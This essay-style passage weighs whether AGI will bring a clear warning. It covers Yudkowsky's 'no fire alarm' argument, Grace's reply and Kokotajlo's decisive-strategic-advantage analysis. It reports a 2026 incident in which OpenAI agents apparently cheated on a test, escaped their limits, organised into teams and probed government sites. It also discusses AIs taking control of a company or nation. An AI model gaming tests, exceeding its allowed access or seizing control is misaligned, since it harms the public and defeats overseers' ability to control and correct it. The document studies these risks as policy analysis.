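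Eliezer Yudkowsky expected many warning signs before AGI but no clear alarm. He thought people would always be able to dispute the signs, because the first impressive tasks that machines master tend to be the ones whose difficulty people have most overestimated. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess was easier than they had thought. Yudkowsky considered AlphaGo's methods much more general than Deep Blue's, but people could still say that Go had also been easier than expected.

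Leading researchers had said they would believe AGI was close when they could see how to build it with current tools, when their own work stopped feeling difficult, or when an AI seemed really smart in conversation. Yudkowsky thought the first sign would come too late for nearly everybody, and that the second might never come because laboratories pay their engineers to do whatever is still hard. He thought an AI that seemed that smart in conversation would already be an AGI.

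Yudkowsky seems to have been wrong about the third, since ChatGPT seemed smart in conversation and most people evidently decided that it wasn't an AGI. A sign he had expected only at the end came earlier. But his main prediction was that people wouldn't agree on what such a sign meant, and they didn't.

### Experts surprised by their own fields

Yudkowsky gave examples of people who were wrong about inventions they were about to make. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one in Chicago. People outside these projects knew even less, and some respected thinkers were still saying four years after the Wrights flew that heavier-than-air flight couldn't be done.

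At a conference, he questioned a panel of well-known AI researchers who had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive achievement that they were very confident AI would not manage in the next two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One said that no system would reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best scores were then between 50 and 60%. Within about six weeks, researchers had a system that reached 70%, which was still below the predicted limit but much closer to it.

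Yudkowsky also used a 2017 survey of 352 researchers that Grace had helped to run. Among respondents asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast reached 50% in 44 years. Among a second group, asked the same about every occupation, it took 121 years. Yudkowsky concluded that the researchers had no real model behind their numbers. A reader suggested a less damning explanation, that the second group had first given dates for four particular jobs and for one they expected to resist automation especially long, which probably pushed their last answer later. Either way, the way the question was asked changed the forecast by 77 years, so a government that waited for such surveys to show AGI coming would be relying on very unstable figures.

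### What a gradual takeoff would change

Some of Yudkowsky's arguments depend on the kind of takeoff he expected. He thought people would remain about as uncertain as they were in 2017 until AGI was very near, because after each breakthrough they still wouldn't know how many more were needed. A reader compared this to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a one. The expected wait is always twenty rolls, even just before the winning roll. The comparison works if AGI depends on one discovery, but not if it needs many small ones that people can count.

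His argument about insiders depends on one project getting far ahead of the others. He pointed out that the most knowledgeable people in a field determine when something happens, so the average researcher's sense of difficulty is a poor guide. He thought there was a significant probability that people outside a secret project would see little sign of what was coming until the equivalent of Hiroshima. That is much less likely if many companies are selling systems of similar quality.

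The Wrights' aeroplane and Fermi's pile are also poor analogies for AI in a gradual takeoff, because an aeroplane that almost flies is nearly useless and a pile just below the threshold can't sustain a chain reaction. If Christiano is right, an AI that is almost an AGI will be making money, and people will find it harder to call AGI impossible. Fermi also had some warning, as Yudkowsky acknowledged that he knew at least three months before the experiment that it would work.

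His other arguments still apply if takeoff is gradual. The students in the experiment had minutes to react as the smoke slowly thickened. He borrowed another comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that people would start preparing at once if astronomers saw an alien fleet that would land in thirty years. He also thought that people who say "later" this year usually say it again next year, as he had seen with people who kept planning to donate to his institute.

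He was most pessimistic about governments and other large institutions. He didn't expect a country that protects every bank account with a nine-digit number to suddenly become competent after criminals steal a hundred million of those numbers, because a country that could respond well would never have chosen such a system. He called this the law of continued failure. He thought it would apply even if AI took twenty years to go from human level to superintelligence, although institutions would then have more chances to prove him wrong.

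### Groups that acted without an alarm

Grace (2021) agreed with about half of the essay but thought its account of alarms was wrong, even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm was ringing. The person who was alone investigated, and the people surrounded by actors stayed where they were. In another film, people heard an alarm and waited for somebody to tell them what to do. She thought alarms help mainly because they wake people up, give them something more objective to point to than their own nervousness, or come with an authority who insists that everyone leave.

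If people often ignore fire alarms, the lack of one for AGI matters less than Yudkowsky supposed. Grace thought that groups usually respond to danger through accumulating evidence and growing discussion, with a few brave people who speak up early and accept the embarrassment. She gave several cases:

- **Ozone.** A few scientists worried first and investigated. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that chemicals called CFCs were depleting the ozone layer, and several countries then banned them.
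- **Recombinant DNA.** A small number of biologists became concerned about experiments that combined genes from different organisms. The concern grew until scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss it, although some colleagues opposed them to the end.
- **Climate change and Covid.** People acted on both without ever agreeing on how much caution was right.

She acknowledged that she knew little about some of these cases, and she had looked specifically for dangers that people did respond to. The cases show that an alarm isn't necessary, but because of how she chose them, they can't show how often groups manage without one. She also accepted that fear of embarrassment slows people's reactions, and she said the usual process didn't look obviously adequate for handling AI.

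How much the delay matters depends on takeoff speed. On the curve from Christiano's case, each doubling of world output takes half as long as the last. When growth reaches 9% a year, roughly nine years remain before output first doubles in a single year. If 1% of influential people are worried at that point and their number doubles every year, they become a majority after a little more than five and a half years, which leaves over three years to respond. If embarrassment stretches each doubling of their number to eighteen months, they need about eight and a half years, which leaves only about six months.

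Grace also pointed out that people build fire alarms, and that the alarms' authority comes from rules written in advance, when writing them didn't look cowardly. She suggested, half-seriously, that sirens could sound from every building when GPT-7 arrived and continue until somebody responsible had checked that it was safe. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay had made a similar point, noting that children practise leaving the building at school. Perhaps people could choose an AI advance beforehand and rehearse their response to it.

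This answers Yudkowsky better than the historical cases do, because it suggests something to do. But the alarm only works if people agree on the rule beforehand and can't quietly cancel it when it becomes burdensome.

### A short lead in a fast world

Even if everyone with power recognizes the danger, a gradual takeoff may give them less time than it seems to. In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if Christiano was right that takeoff would be gradual. He assumed that the AI transition would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

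Kokotajlo argued that since the Industrial Revolution, a country thirty years ahead of all others could often have conquered the world. For example, ironclad steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress goes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years should give the same advantage, and technology companies often have leads of that size. A company could keep its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's published ones, and spies might not help its rivals quickly enough. The Soviet Union had agents inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He put the chance that some project would be able to take over the world at 30% or more.

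Christiano replied that a company needs chips, energy and other people's technology, and that a company that refused to trade would fall behind those that traded. Dai thought a company could get around this by selling access to its AI without revealing how it worked, much as Google does with its search engine.

Kokotajlo himself raised the most damaging objection. By January 2021, in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he had concluded that his "original argument was wrong" because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the rest of the world publishes 100 ideas a year and one company has 100 secret ones. The company is a year ahead. If the world speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year and the company adds another 100 secrets, its lead grows to 200 ideas but shrinks to about ten weeks.

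Its lead has grown in ideas and shrunk in time. To have an advantage like the one Kokotajlo described, it would need thirty years' worth of ideas at the old rate, or 3,000. How long that takes depends on its share of all new ideas and on how much research has sped up:

| Company's share of new ideas | Research 10 times faster | Research 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 years | 2.9 years |
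| 30% | 9.7 years | About 1 year |

The correction therefore badly weakens Kokotajlo's argument at the slow end of his range. At the fast end, a company could get far enough ahead within a takeoff of a few years. In the *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he still guessed that having 30% of the important research in one corporation at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. He added that Christiano agreed a major nation might pull ahead and win a war easily. Kokotajlo thought a company could gain such an advantage by taking control of a nation through lobbying and activism, perhaps after its own AIs had taken control of the company.

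Secrecy shortens the warning outsiders get, even if nobody takes over the world. In Kokotajlo's 2019 sketch, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the transition. If outsiders see only systems a year behind the best, they will think they have four years when they have three. A response that takes three and a half years would seem fast enough but finish six months late.

### The 2026 test

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 resembled a milder form of the danger people had feared, but it did not follow years of good behavior by OpenAI's agents. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test scored them. Soon after the attack, the cognitive scientist Marcus wrote in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that they had no large goals of their own and were trying to cheat on a test. The attack is therefore better evidence about agents escaping their limits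 than about agents carrying out a patient, hidden plan.

Recognising what had happened in the Hugging Face attack took longer than the attack itself. The AI researcher Cotra, who worked on the independent investigation, admitted in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she began with a "fundamentally incorrect conception" of the event. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one had created several others, and did not expect that they had organised themselves into large teams. She called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one people get.

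Others drew different lessons from the same facts. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI quoted by The Indian Express, said the agents' behaviour was evidence of how badly the company had tested and contained them, and that calling software reckless excused the company. She wanted companies to have a duty to test systems and report incidents, with legal liability for foreseeable harm. Marcus noted that OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards for the test, and that one engineer thought its report read like marketing, but still concluded that the attack "should be a wake up call". In late October the journalist Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, described the early reactions as panic and argued that the agents had followed a logical path because nobody had restricted them properly.

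Some of these readings are compatible. Poor containment and worrying behaviour can both be real, and a company that can't contain an agent has a problem even if the agent is only trying to pass a test. But a minister who wanted a reason to wait could easily have found one. Yudkowsky's prediction that the warning signs would always be open to dispute holds up well here.

The industry did react. OpenAI followed its two-week pause in August with a wider one in September, after its agents had probed US government sites, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026). OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

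In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside the laboratories, then coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, then cooperating globally. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to set a pace and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, according to the Indian news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

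Yudkowsky had not expected this. In 2017 he predicted that even when AGI was nearly ready, prestigious heads of AI groups would still be writing articles calling it foolish to worry about the end of the world. He also expected any general panic to arise by coincidence and focus on trivial dangers, but the alarm of 2026 was about agents out of human control. Events since July look more like what Grace described, with early worriers making it less embarrassing for others to speak. Outside evaluators with real authority could also become the kind of deliberately built alarm she had in mind.

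Acceptance was weaker in government. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. The same day he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026). He had already said that the United States was not going to put on the brakes. The United States and China agreed that month to set up a channel for AI incidents, a small response, but one that needs both governments.

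The accord came 80 days after the attack began. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every three to four months, as recent measurements suggest, it grew by between 50 and 90% in that time. At that rate, it would double six to eight times, a 64- to 256-fold increase, before a government that needs two years to pass and enforce a binding law had done so. The trend may not last, but these figures give an idea of how quickly a warning can go out of date.

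The pauses also show why a company that accepts a warning may not be able to do much about it alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* estimates that removing any one company would slow AI progress by less than 10%, so a year's progress would take at most about thirteen months. Removing a company might even speed progress up if its researchers moved to a stronger rival. Alexander preferred that each laboratory say publicly that it would slow down if the others did, which protesters had marched on company headquarters to demand. He also wanted laboratories to lobby governments for an agreement and work out in advance how to verify one. In terms of the five premises, many people at one company can accept the danger while those who could stop every company at once do not.

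Kokotajlo now works directly on the problem of time. "AI 2040", a plan he published with co-authors and discussed on Lawfare's podcast, would delay superintelligence by having the United States and China make their AI research highly transparent to each other, so that neither has to race. If it worked, it would reduce secrecy as well as slow AI progress, but it needs the kind of agreement between governments that the events of 2026 had barely begun to produce.

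### Where six writers stood

The table gives the positions these writers took mainly between 2008 and 2021. Several doubted more than one premise, so the last column lists the doubt that mattered most to each writer's argument.

| Writer | View of continuity | Signals they expected | Premise they doubted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Expected a sharp threshold, possibly after years of useful AI | Ambiguous signs that nobody could agree on, and perhaps few outside the leading project | That people with power would accept the signs |
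| Bostrom | Thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, and his model allowed a smooth but steep curve | Rising ability, with good behaviour from weak systems that could mislead people | That weaker systems would show milder forms of the danger |
| Hanson | Expected many small advances in AI, and rare shifts to much faster economic growth | Small, frequent failures, lost jobs, and experts reporting progress on hard problems | None strongly, if there was no foom |
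| Christiano | Expected gradual progress, with about a 30% chance of a fast takeoff | Weaker AI that visibly transformed the economy | That people would have enough time unless they prepared early |
| Grace | Found large jumps uncommon, though less rare than she had first thought | Evidence that built up slowly and stayed open to dispute | That people would accept it quickly, since embarrassment slows them down |
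| Kokotajlo | Accepted a gradual takeoff for the sake of argument | Possibly small failures and wide concern, with economic growth a late and unreliable sign | That enough time would remain before one actor or group of AIs got too far ahead |
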